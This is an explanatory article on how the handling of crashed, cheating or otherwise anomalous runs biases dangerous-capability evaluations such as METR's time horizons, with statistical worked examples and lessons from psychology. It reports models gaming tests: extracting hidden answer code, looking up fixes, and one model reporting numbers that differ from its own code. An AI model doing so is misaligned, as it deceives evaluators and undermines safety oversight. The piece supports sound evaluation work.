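# How Excluding Anomalous Runs Distorts Dangerous Capability Evaluations

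## What an anomalous run is and who decides what happens to it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon, or carry out AI research without human direction. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, let it try each one several times, and count how often it succeeds. Some attempts go wrong in ways that have little to do with the model's ability. For example, the test machine might crash, the task might turn out to be impossible, or the model might decline to take part or pass by finding the answer key. Someone then has to decide whether to count the attempt and how to score it.

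Developers use these scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, prototyped an approach in which a developer plans stronger safeguards as measured capability rises, and many AI developers have since adopted policies built on it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. This is a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability or stays below a stated threshold. A developer that cannot make such a claim may have to take precautions. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra protections after it failed to rule out that these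 systems could help someone create a biological weapon.

A task is one problem, with instructions, an environment to work in and a way of marking the result. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from launch to score. The score is the outcome that gets counted, usually pass or fail. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Evaluators therefore repeat each task. Each repeat is called a seed and differs from the others only by chance. Since a model by itself only produces text, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions in the test environment. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did in a run and what the environment returned. Transcripts can be very long. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the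 length of many of AISI's own transcripts to that of novels.

An anomalous run is one that someone has reason to treat differently from an ordinary success or failure. A log file may record an error code, but a person, or a program that a person wrote, decides whether the error makes the run anomalous.

### A time horizon evaluation, step by step

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works (models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete).

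To get the number, METR first hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results. Write *t* for a task's human time, *h* for the model's time horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve. The predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, which matches the definition. The fit starts from the observed success rate on each task, so *h* depends directly on whether an evaluator records two passes out of six or two out of five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives each task's weight as one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a disputed run counts for more in a small family than in a large one.

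The same ratio on this scale can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

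*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR conducts such an evaluation, and METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an example. The team first connects the model and learns how it behaves on a small development set of tasks, kept separate from the ones that count. It uses this set for elicitation, which means working on prompts, tools or training to bring out the model's best performance. It picks a scaffold and makes adjustments to remove spurious failures, which come from something easily fixed, such as a bug or a refusal, rather than from a limit of the model's ability. This already takes a lot of judgment about which scaffold to use, which failures look fixable and when to stop. The choice of scaffold can matter a great deal. When METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the preliminary time-horizon estimate was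 below an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical.

METR then runs the larger test set, making six independent runs of each task, around a thousand runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write. Whoever sets these limits affects the results, because a run that would have succeeded with more time or tokens counts as a failure. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed up to then, but the model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million.

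The thousand runs would in theory take about a day, but METR restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Each time, it has to decide whether a run broke or just went badly, and whether to restart only that run or every run of the task.

After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for cheating, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules (also called reward hacking). Language models, keyword searches and people all flag suspicious runs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 went through 385 runs. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions and picks the keywords strongly influences which runs people review.

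Several reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them, which means changing a run's recorded outcome. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, they changed a pass to a failure when the cheating was unambiguous and had made the attempt look successful. In hard cases, whoever reads the transcript has to judge whether the cheating is unambiguous.

The last decision is whether to publish. METR's policy is to release a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's capacity is limited. In its May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon figure.

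Evaluators also decide which tasks to include and which human attempts to count. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This is an exclusion rule, a stated rule for which runs to discard, repeat or rescore, applied to people instead of models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back in and got time horizons 28–47% higher, but the rate at which horizons double hardly changed.

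### What can go wrong, and what an evaluator can do about it

There are a few kinds of anomalous runs. Several of the figures below come from AISI, which studied 6,390 runs by agents built on nine models. The agents worked on 71 hacking puzzles, which works out to an average of ten runs per model on each puzzle.

- A crash. The test machine, the network or the model provider's service fails before the model has finished.
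- A timeout. The model reaches its limit of time or tokens with the work incomplete. Perhaps it was stuck, or perhaps it was nearly there.
- A broken task. The instructions are ambiguous, or the task requires a tool the model doesn't have. METR found both faults when it looked through failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- A faulty scaffold. The model and the software around it fail to mesh. AISI instructed its agents to use a tool on every turn, and two of them did so less than half the time.
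- A refusal. One of AISI's agents declined the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off the provider's filter for policy violations in 30%.
- Cheating. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model extract hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.
- An odd transcript. The run has a score, but something in the record doesn't fit it.

Odd transcripts may be the hardest to classify. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the researcher peralice described skimming runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from the ones in its own code. A more hurried reviewer would have cleared those runs as false alarms.

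An evaluator can do five things with an anomalous run of any kind. Suppose a model attempts a task six times. Two runs pass, three fail in the ordinary way and one crashes.

| Treatment of the crashed run | What the evaluator does | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | Records it with the ordinary failures | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Count as success | Records it as a pass | 3 of 6 (50%) |
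| Discard | Removes it from the count | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Repeat | Runs the task again and keeps the new result | 2 or 3 of 6 |
| Repair | Fixes the fault and lets the run continue from there | 2 or 3 of 6 |

METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines allow evaluators to count a spurious failure, such as a crash, as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to find the most a model might be able to do. A cheating run, by contrast, has a passing score that the evaluator has reason to distrust. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon with cheating runs counted as failures, counted as successes, and excluded, and the estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

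Counting every crashed run as a failure is also a choice about how to treat anomalous runs, and often a bad one. AISI warns that bugs can lead evaluators who look only at pass rates to underestimate what a model can do in the real world. Failing a task that nobody could have passed is not evidence that a model is weak, so evaluators who step in are often correcting a clear error.

### Why an error that makes a model look safe is worse

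The way an evaluator treats anomalous runs can raise or lower a score. Discarding successes or counting broken runs as failures makes the model look weaker and therefore safer. Discarding genuine failures or counting cheating as success makes it look stronger and more dangerous.

For a rule-out claim, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high. The claim needs an upper limit on what the model can do. If an inflated score is still under the threshold, an accurate one would be too, but a score that is too low can hide a model that is over it. One genuine success is enough to refute "the model cannot do this", and no number of failures quite proves it, so a single discarded success may have been the only evidence of the danger. A false alarm makes a developer spend time and money on safeguards it didn't need, which is less serious than releasing a dangerous model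 without safeguards after a false all-clear.

METR's practice follows this reasoning. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined four ways its evaluation might have gone badly wrong, all of which would have underestimated the model. Its worst-case projection for the following six months was a time horizon of about 13.5 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophes it was worried about. Counting every cheating run as a success did not change METR's conclusion.

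By the middle of 2026, most of that room was gone. METR does not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and it based its rule-out claim on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. In its November summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Harder tests would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that they become more expensive to build as models improve. When a model may be close to the threshold, how evaluators handle a few anomalous runs can determine whether the estimate falls above or below it.

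Overstatement still does harm. Unneeded safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, and people stop listening to evaluators who raise too many false alarms.

### Who gains from which answer

Developers have reasons to want both low and high scores. A low score on a dangerous capability means fewer safeguards and a quicker release, but a high time horizon, which comes from the same runs, is good advertising. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and that the tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its own result, even by accident.

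Developers also have a say in what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit the Mythos 5.2 summary before METR signed off on the final text. These rights don't prevent public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

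An evaluator paid by the company whose model it tests has a reason to please that company. METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, but it uses a significant amount of free tokens from these companies and needs their cooperation to test models before release. It may also be biased in the other direction, since an organisation that exists to warn of AI risks may find an alarming result easier to believe. Critics who reanalyse published runs, hoping to show that progress is faster or slower than reported, are no more neutral, because they can choose among the same ways of handling anomalous runs and already know how each would change the result.

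These decisions can distort a result even when everyone acts in good faith. People tend to look harder at results that surprise them, so they find more faults in those results. To check whether it had underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read through failed runs, identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated without them. The check was sensible and METR disclosed it, but nobody had searched the successful runs for tasks that were broken in the model's favour. The correction was therefore almost certain to raise the estimate, and METR itself called it "a highly biased procedure".

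## How exclusion after the fact changes a score

Suppose a model has a true success rate *p* on some set of tasks. After the runs finish, a reviewer looks for anomalous ones and discards a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. A run then counts as a success only if it succeeded and the reviewer kept it, which has probability p(1 − a). It counts as a failure with probability (1 − p)(1 − b). The reported success rate is the remaining successes divided by all the remaining runs:

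reported rate = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Subtracting *p* gives the error:

error = p(1 − p)(b − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Unless the model always succeeds or always fails, the error is zero only when *a* equals *b*, no matter how many runs are discarded. A reviewer who discards half of all runs at random still gets the right score on average, though with more noise.

The table shows what happens to a model that makes 100 runs and succeeds in 30.

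| What the reviewer does | a | b | Successes kept | Runs kept | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Discards a fifth of each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 24 | 80 | 30% |
| Reads only the successes and discards 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 24 | 94 | 25.5% |
| Reads only the failures and discards 20 | 0 | 0.29 | 30 | 80 | 37.5% |
| Reads everything but doubts successes more | 0.4 | 0.1 | 18 | 81 | 22.2% |

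The reviewer in the last row read every transcript but didn't judge them all equally strictly, and so ended up with the score furthest below the true rate.

A reviewer who reads only failures can be right about every discarded run and still bias the score. When METR dropped the seven faulty tasks it had found in failed runs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon rose by 28%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the common advice to treat a 0% pass rate over many attempts as a sign of a broken task before concluding that the model is incapable. This is sensible, but an evaluator who makes only this check will correct scores only upwards.

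An audit can look for faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well AI agents work at a computer's command line, and found faults in 28. Most of the improvement in scores after repairs came from five tasks on which the marking had rejected valid solutions. Pass rates on those tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%. Other repairs removed credit for wrong solutions and lowered pass rates. At least on this benchmark, the faults that lowered scores outweighed those that raised them, but the auditors had to check for both kinds to establish this.

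### Discarding, rescoring and repeating give different numbers

The formula applies when runs are discarded. If the reviewer in the third row had instead rescored the 6 doubtful successes as failures, the result would have been 24 of 100, or 24%, rather than 25.5%. The difference is small here but grows with the number of doubtful runs.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, audited successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. In 63% of its successes, the model Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix instead of working it out. The model originally scored 87.1%. If that 63% applies to the scored runs, counting them as failures would lower the score to about 32%, while discarding them would lower it to about 71%. When Cursor repeated the test with access to the fixes blocked, the model scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks it had cheated on. Discarding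 came close to this result partly by luck, since it assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it looked up the answer as on the others.

### What this does to a time horizon

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

reported odds = true odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

METR's time horizon comes from a logistic curve in which the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (h/t)^β, where *h* is the 50% horizon. If a reviewer discards a fixed share of successes and a fixed share of failures at every task length, the odds change by a constant factor *k*, and the horizon becomes h × k^(1/β). METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which implies a *β* of about 0.8. Discarding one success in five and no failures would shorten that 50% horizon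 by about 24%, to just over two hours.

The shares may well vary with task length, for example if reviewers check long runs more carefully. According to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, when a logistic regression uses only the complete cases, the estimated slope stays correct if the chance of being missing depends only on the outcome. If that chance also depends on the predictor, which here is task length, the slope is generally biased. The curve then has the wrong steepness as well as the wrong position, and an 80% horizon can be off by a different factor from a 50% horizon.

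### When one success is enough

Some evaluations ask only whether a model can do something at all, so a single success counts as showing the capability. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one success in *k* runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Benchmark reports often use the name pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. With 10 runs and a 10% chance of success per run, it is 65.1%. If a reviewer dismisses half of all successes as odd, each run has only a 5% chance of producing a success that survives review, and the chance of seeing at least one such success in 10 runs falls to 40.1%. The evaluation then misses the capability more often than it finds it. The result is the same whether the reviewer discards the odd successes or rescores them as failures.

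When a model succeeds once and fails nine times, evaluators are likely to re-examine the success. That run is also likely to look strange, since the model may have found an unusual route or been lucky.

In such a test, discarding failed runs can't create a success, but repeating them gives the model more attempts. Five extra runs would raise the chance of at least one success from 65.1% to 79.4%.

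METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it attempt two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each project failed, though one made notably more progress than GPT-5 had. Five failures alone are weak evidence, because a model with a 10% chance of success per run would fail all five 59% of the time. With so few attempts, a reviewer's decision about one partial success could change the result.

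### Three reasons for a missing result

Often a run is excluded without anyone choosing to discard it. It never produces a score, so the evaluator calculates the result from the other runs. The effect on the result depends on why the score is missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin. *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* gives definitions that carry over easily to model evaluations.

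Results are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to anything relevant to the question. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe a case that comes close in *Propensity Inference*. They collected over 600,000 samples to study when models act in ways that people would disapprove of, and around 6% of samples failed to complete. They noted that such errors matter only if they suppress one kind of outcome more than another, for instance because a particular action by the model crashes the test environment. They scanned the error messages and found that over 95% came from outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the key that gives access to the model. The errors also came in bursts, in which every new run failed for a short time and then none did. This suggested that most of the failed runs had stopped before the model wrote anything, in which case *a*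 and *b* are equal.

The confusing term "missing at random" means that whether a result is missing depends on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the task, but not on the outcome once that is taken into account. Suppose a model would pass 80 of 100 runs of a short task and 20 of 100 runs of a long one. Crashes destroy 10% of the short runs and 50% of the long ones, whether or not the model was going to pass. That leaves 72 successes in 90 short runs and 10 in 50 long runs. Pooling them gives 82 of 140, or 58.6%, although the true average is 50%. Across both tasks, crashes removed 18% of the successes and 42% of the failures. But within each task they removed equal shares of both, so the pass rates are still 80% and 20%, and averaging them gives the correct 50%.

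This repair works only if some runs of every kind remain. In one experiment, *TeamGym* (2026), a test of how AI agents make decisions in teams, gave all the information to a single model. Of 2,632 scheduled inputs, 17.5% were too long for the model to read. *TeamGym* reported how many there were and left them out of the success rate. The reason for each omission is known exactly, but if a given model never ran an input of that length, its results don't show how it would have done on one.

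Results are missing not at random when their absence depends on the outcome itself, even among runs of the same task. This is hard to detect from an error count alone. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), which had models manage a simulated supply chain, calls to two models failed for different reasons. GPT-6 Luna's calls hit the account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the software respected that limit. DeepSeek's model still failed seven times in the second round, each time because it used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. It probably found those problems difficult, so excluding the seven calls would inflate its score. Excluding the calls that failed because of the account limit would not inflate GPT-6 Luna's.

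Sometimes the direction of the error is unclear. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response in 2.2% of cases in one experiment and 19.6% in another. The researchers thought the empty responses might be related to the model's tendency to hedge, which could distort the comparison in either direction. They excluded the model from their claims about confirmation bias, where 17.5% of its responses were empty.

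The scores alone can't show whether results are missing at random, because the scores needed to tell are the missing ones. Evaluators have to look for other evidence, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their error messages. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* goes further with an experiment that ran a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit. Under the strictest limit, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, but only 2.1% did with three times the resources. Yet the success rate hardly changed. Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway, so discarding them would have raised the score. If the true success rate was 30% and all of the 5.8% of runs that crashed would have failed, discarding them would give a reported rate of about 32%.

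With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but successes rose by almost 4, because the model could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory. A run that crashes under a tight limit may therefore be one that would have failed anyway or one that would have succeeded with more resources.

An unfinished run can still be a valid result. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) treats a run that uses up its budget as an observed failure, which is right if the question is what the model can do within that budget. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, also counts crashed runs as failures and describes this as conservative. That is true when a developer wants to advertise a model's skill, but the opposite is true for a rule-out claim, because counting crashes as failures makes the model look safer.

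### Why long runs are a particular problem

Longer runs have more time to break. If each hour carries a 2% chance of a fatal fault, a one-hour run has a 2% chance of failing this way and a twelve-hour run has a 21.5% chance. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark whose runs last at least 12 hours, found that the risk isn't always constant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. The published scores use only valid runs, and for several tasks GPT-5.4 had fewer than the intended three. ByteDance considers it fair for unreliable service to affect the results, because an agent in real use would face the same interruptions. That reasoning makes less sense for a dangerous capability, because an attacker whose connection drops can start again.

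Faults that are equally likely at any hour still remove a larger share of failures than of successes, because models tend to take longer to fail than to succeed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of tasks and found that failed runs had between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps than successful ones. If successes take 10 hours and failures 15, with the same 2% risk of a fault per hour, faults destroy 18% of the successes and 26% of the failures, and a true success rate of 30% is reported as 32.2%. This bias is modest, and it is in the cautious direction for a danger test because it overstates capability. It would reverse on tasks where models fail by giving up early.

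The larger problem with losing long runs is that they often carry the most information. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses a standard result from the theory of testing that an attempt at a task provides information about a model's ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where *p* is the model's probability of passing. This is highest at a pass rate of 50%, where one attempt provides about as much information as 25 attempts at a task the model passes 99% of the time. Today's strongest models pass nearly all short tasks, so the tasks they pass about half the time are mostly long ones, and there are few of them.

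When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the same runs as failures gave a much narrower interval of 5 to 40 hours, but only because METR had replaced the missing data with an assumption.

Tasks that every model fails also carry little information by Ndzomga's measure, and rankings based on only the hardest tasks were the least reliable of those Ndzomga tried. That is a good reason to drop such tasks from a leaderboard, but not from a danger test, where the first success on a task that no model could do before may be the most important result.

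### Choosing a rule after seeing the results

The bias described so far comes from a reviewer applying one rule unevenly. A different bias arises when an evaluator chooses among several reasonable rules after seeing how each changes the score.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains enough figures to show the range of possible scores. METR considered whether to count successful cheating as success and whether to keep the seven faulty tasks.

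| | All tasks kept | Seven faulty tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | about 3 h 50 min | about 5 h 15 min |

Each of these four figures is defensible, and the highest is nearly twice the lowest. METR published all of them and used its usual method for the main estimate. An evaluator who published only one, chosen after looking at the table, could change the result by almost a factor of two without breaking any rule.

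Choosing an exclusion rule based on the results biases the score even if every rule is right on average. Suppose there are two rules, each equally likely to give a score 4 points too high or 4 points too low, independently of the other. An evaluator who always uses the same rule has no bias. One who calculates both scores and reports the lower will be 4 points too low three times out of four and 4 points too high once in four, an average of 2 points too low. With three rules, the average is 3 points too low. In practice, the rules apply to the same runs, so their errors partly coincide and the bias is smaller. It disappears only if the rules always agree or the choice doesn't depend on the results.

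An evaluator can bias the score without aiming for a low one, by accepting the first exclusion rule if its result looks plausible and trying another if it doesn't. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, and have shown in experiments how easily they lead to false findings.

METR constructed an extreme example of selection after the fact to see how long a time horizon its tasks could measure. It imagined a composite agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was under three. METR noted that the method picks whichever agent got "luckiest" on each task, and that no real agent with one attempt per task would come close.

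The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks, with 882 runs for each agent setup, and excluded some runs in which the simulated user had made a mistake. Restoring them all changed no score by more than 0.8 percentage points, and excluding every run with any such mistake changed none by more than 2. But a few disputed runs can have a large effect. METR rescored 14 of 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating, about 4%, and the time horizon fell by more than a quarter, from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. All 14 changes went in the same direction, and a time horizon is more sensitive than a plain success rate.

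### Why more seeds don't help

The bias does not depend on the number of runs. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a reviewer who discards a fifth of the successes and none of the failures will report about 25.5%, whether the model makes a hundred runs or a million. More runs narrow the confidence interval around that biased estimate. With 100 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 17% to 34%, which still includes the true rate. With 10,000 runs, it is 24.7% to 26.4%, which excludes the true rate and makes the evaluator confident in a wrong estimate.

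More runs can help when two rules differ only by chance, because their results get closer as the number of runs grows, leaving less to gain from choosing between them. More runs can also make up for successes that a reviewer dismisses at random. In the example with a 10% success rate, 21 runs with half the successes dismissed give about the same chance of seeing at least one success as 10 runs with none dismissed. But if the model always succeeds by the same strange route, and the reviewer always dismisses that route, more runs will not reveal the capability.

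When scoring rules disagree about what counts as success, running more seeds doesn't make their results converge. With more seeds, METR could have estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more precisely whether it counted cheating as failure or as success, but it would still have had to choose between the two rules.

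## What psychology and medicine learned about excluding data

Psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities. They worried mainly about false positives, findings of effects that don't exist. By convention, psychologists call a result significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. This should limit false positives to one in twenty tests where there is no effect, but only if the researcher would have analysed any other data the same way.

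Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when researchers can choose how to analyse their data. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, analysed each in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis was statistically significant.

| What the simulated researcher could choose | False positives |
|---|---|
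| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 gave no significant result | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental groups | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

They didn't simulate excluding individual participants or responses, but they named it as one of the choices that could push the rate even higher. In roughly 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found that researchers had used several cut-offs for discarding slow responses, ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the best result.

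Simmons and colleagues also ran real experiments. In one, students listened to a song and then gave their date of birth. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental piece, a statistically significant difference even though a song can't change anyone's age. The researchers first reported only 20 of the 34 students, leaving out a third group that had heard a children's song. They had also checked the results after every ten or so participants, and the difference was significant only when they adjusted for the age of each student's father.

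### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run a single, reasonable analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem, because different data would have led them to another, equally reasonable analysis. Gelman and Loken saw no reason to think that researchers regularly try one analysis after another until something works. They regretted the spread of the term "researcher degrees of freedom" because people who know they tried only one analysis may assume that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

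One of their examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The study was supposed to include only women who were more than five days from the start of their period, but 9 of the 24 women in one sample didn't meet this condition. The other sample had an age limit of 40 but included women up to 47. Across both samples, the researchers excluded 31% of participants for answers that were too imprecise or unsure. They compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and ignored the rest. If Beall and Tracy had found many women wearing red in the first few days of the cycle, they could have switched to the other study's rule and felt they were following the literature.

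Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to fault researchers for what they would have done with different data, because statistical significance is itself a claim about data that didn't occur. It describes how often chance alone would produce such a result. The same goes for the confidence interval around a model's pass rate, which is really a 95% interval only if the evaluator would have applied the same rules to any other set of runs. An evaluator who discards a run can therefore ask whether they would also have discarded it if the score had landed on the other side of the threshold. When researchers insist, as they often do, that they would have done the same whatever the data, Gelman and Loken ask why they didn't preregister the plan, meaning put it on record before seeing any results.

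Many psychologists admit to having decided whether to exclude data after looking at the impact on the results. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 38% of respondents with no special incentive to be honest said they had done this, compared with 43% of those who knew that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity. An estimate that also used respondents' guesses about their colleagues came to 62%. Those who admitted the practice mostly thought it was defensible. The survey asked only whether they had ever done it, so some may have done it just once.

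Bakker and Wicherts then looked for signs of the practice in published articles. They compared 92 articles that reported removing outliers, which are values far from the rest, with 61 that reported no exclusions. They had preregistered the prediction that the articles with removals would have weaker evidence and more errors, but they found no significant difference. This result doesn't show that removing outliers is harmless, because many of the researchers who reported no exclusions had probably lost or excluded data without mentioning it. In 41% of their articles, the sample size implied by the statistical tests didn't match the one in the text.

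### Outlier rules can do harm even when nobody chooses them

An exclusion rule can distort results even if it is fixed in advance. Many psychologists remove every value more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. Bakker and Wicherts (2014) simulated this practice in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error* and found that the false positive rate rose above 20% on a short, difficult test with a cut-off of two standard deviations. The rate rose further when researchers could adjust the cut-off after seeing its effect. Bakker and Wicherts recommend keeping the outliers and using statistical tests that are robust to them.

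On a difficult test, most people score near zero, so the few who do well look like outliers. Results of dangerous capability evaluations often follow the same pattern. Suppose a model succeeds in one of ten runs, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, which puts the success 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Excluding runs more than two standard deviations from the mean would remove the success and leave a score of zero. Evaluators are unlikely to apply such a rule to pass/fail scores, but a reviewer who distrusts a success because it looks unlike the other nine runs is doing something similar.

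Psychologists also disagree about whether to look for outliers in all the data together or in each experimental group separately. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found both methods in wide use and showed that looking within each group can produce false positive rates as high as 43%. A significance test starts by assuming that the treatment does nothing and that the groups are therefore alike. Separate cut-offs contradict that assumption, because a response of two seconds might count as an outlier in one group and normal in the other. André concludes more generally that any exclusion procedure that isn't blind to the hypothesis may produce too many false positives.

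In an AI evaluation, the groups might be a new model and an old one, or the same model with and without safeguards. A reviewer who knows which model wrote a transcript may unknowingly apply a stricter standard to one group. Hiding the model's name would help, but reviewers may still recognise it by its style.

Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, objected that blind exclusion can still bias results. André had mostly simulated groups that don't differ. Karch simulated two groups with averages 0.8 standard deviations apart and removed outliers using a single cut-off for everyone. In a typical case with 250 participants, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true difference only 56% of the time. The cut-off had mainly removed low values from the lower group and high values from the higher group, which brought the two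 averages closer together. If an evaluator did this when comparing a new model with a weaker, older one, the new model would lose some of its best runs and the older model some of its worst, so the advance would seem smaller than it was. Removing outliers can also exaggerate a difference. In one of Karch's scenarios, where one group's values were much more spread out than the other's, it overstated the difference by 191%.

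Another reply to André, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends separate cut-offs when a shared one would make selection bias worse. Evaluators can face this problem too. If they discard every run longer than six hours on the assumption that it got stuck, the same rule applies to all models, but it would remove many genuine attempts by a slow model and hardly any by a fast one.

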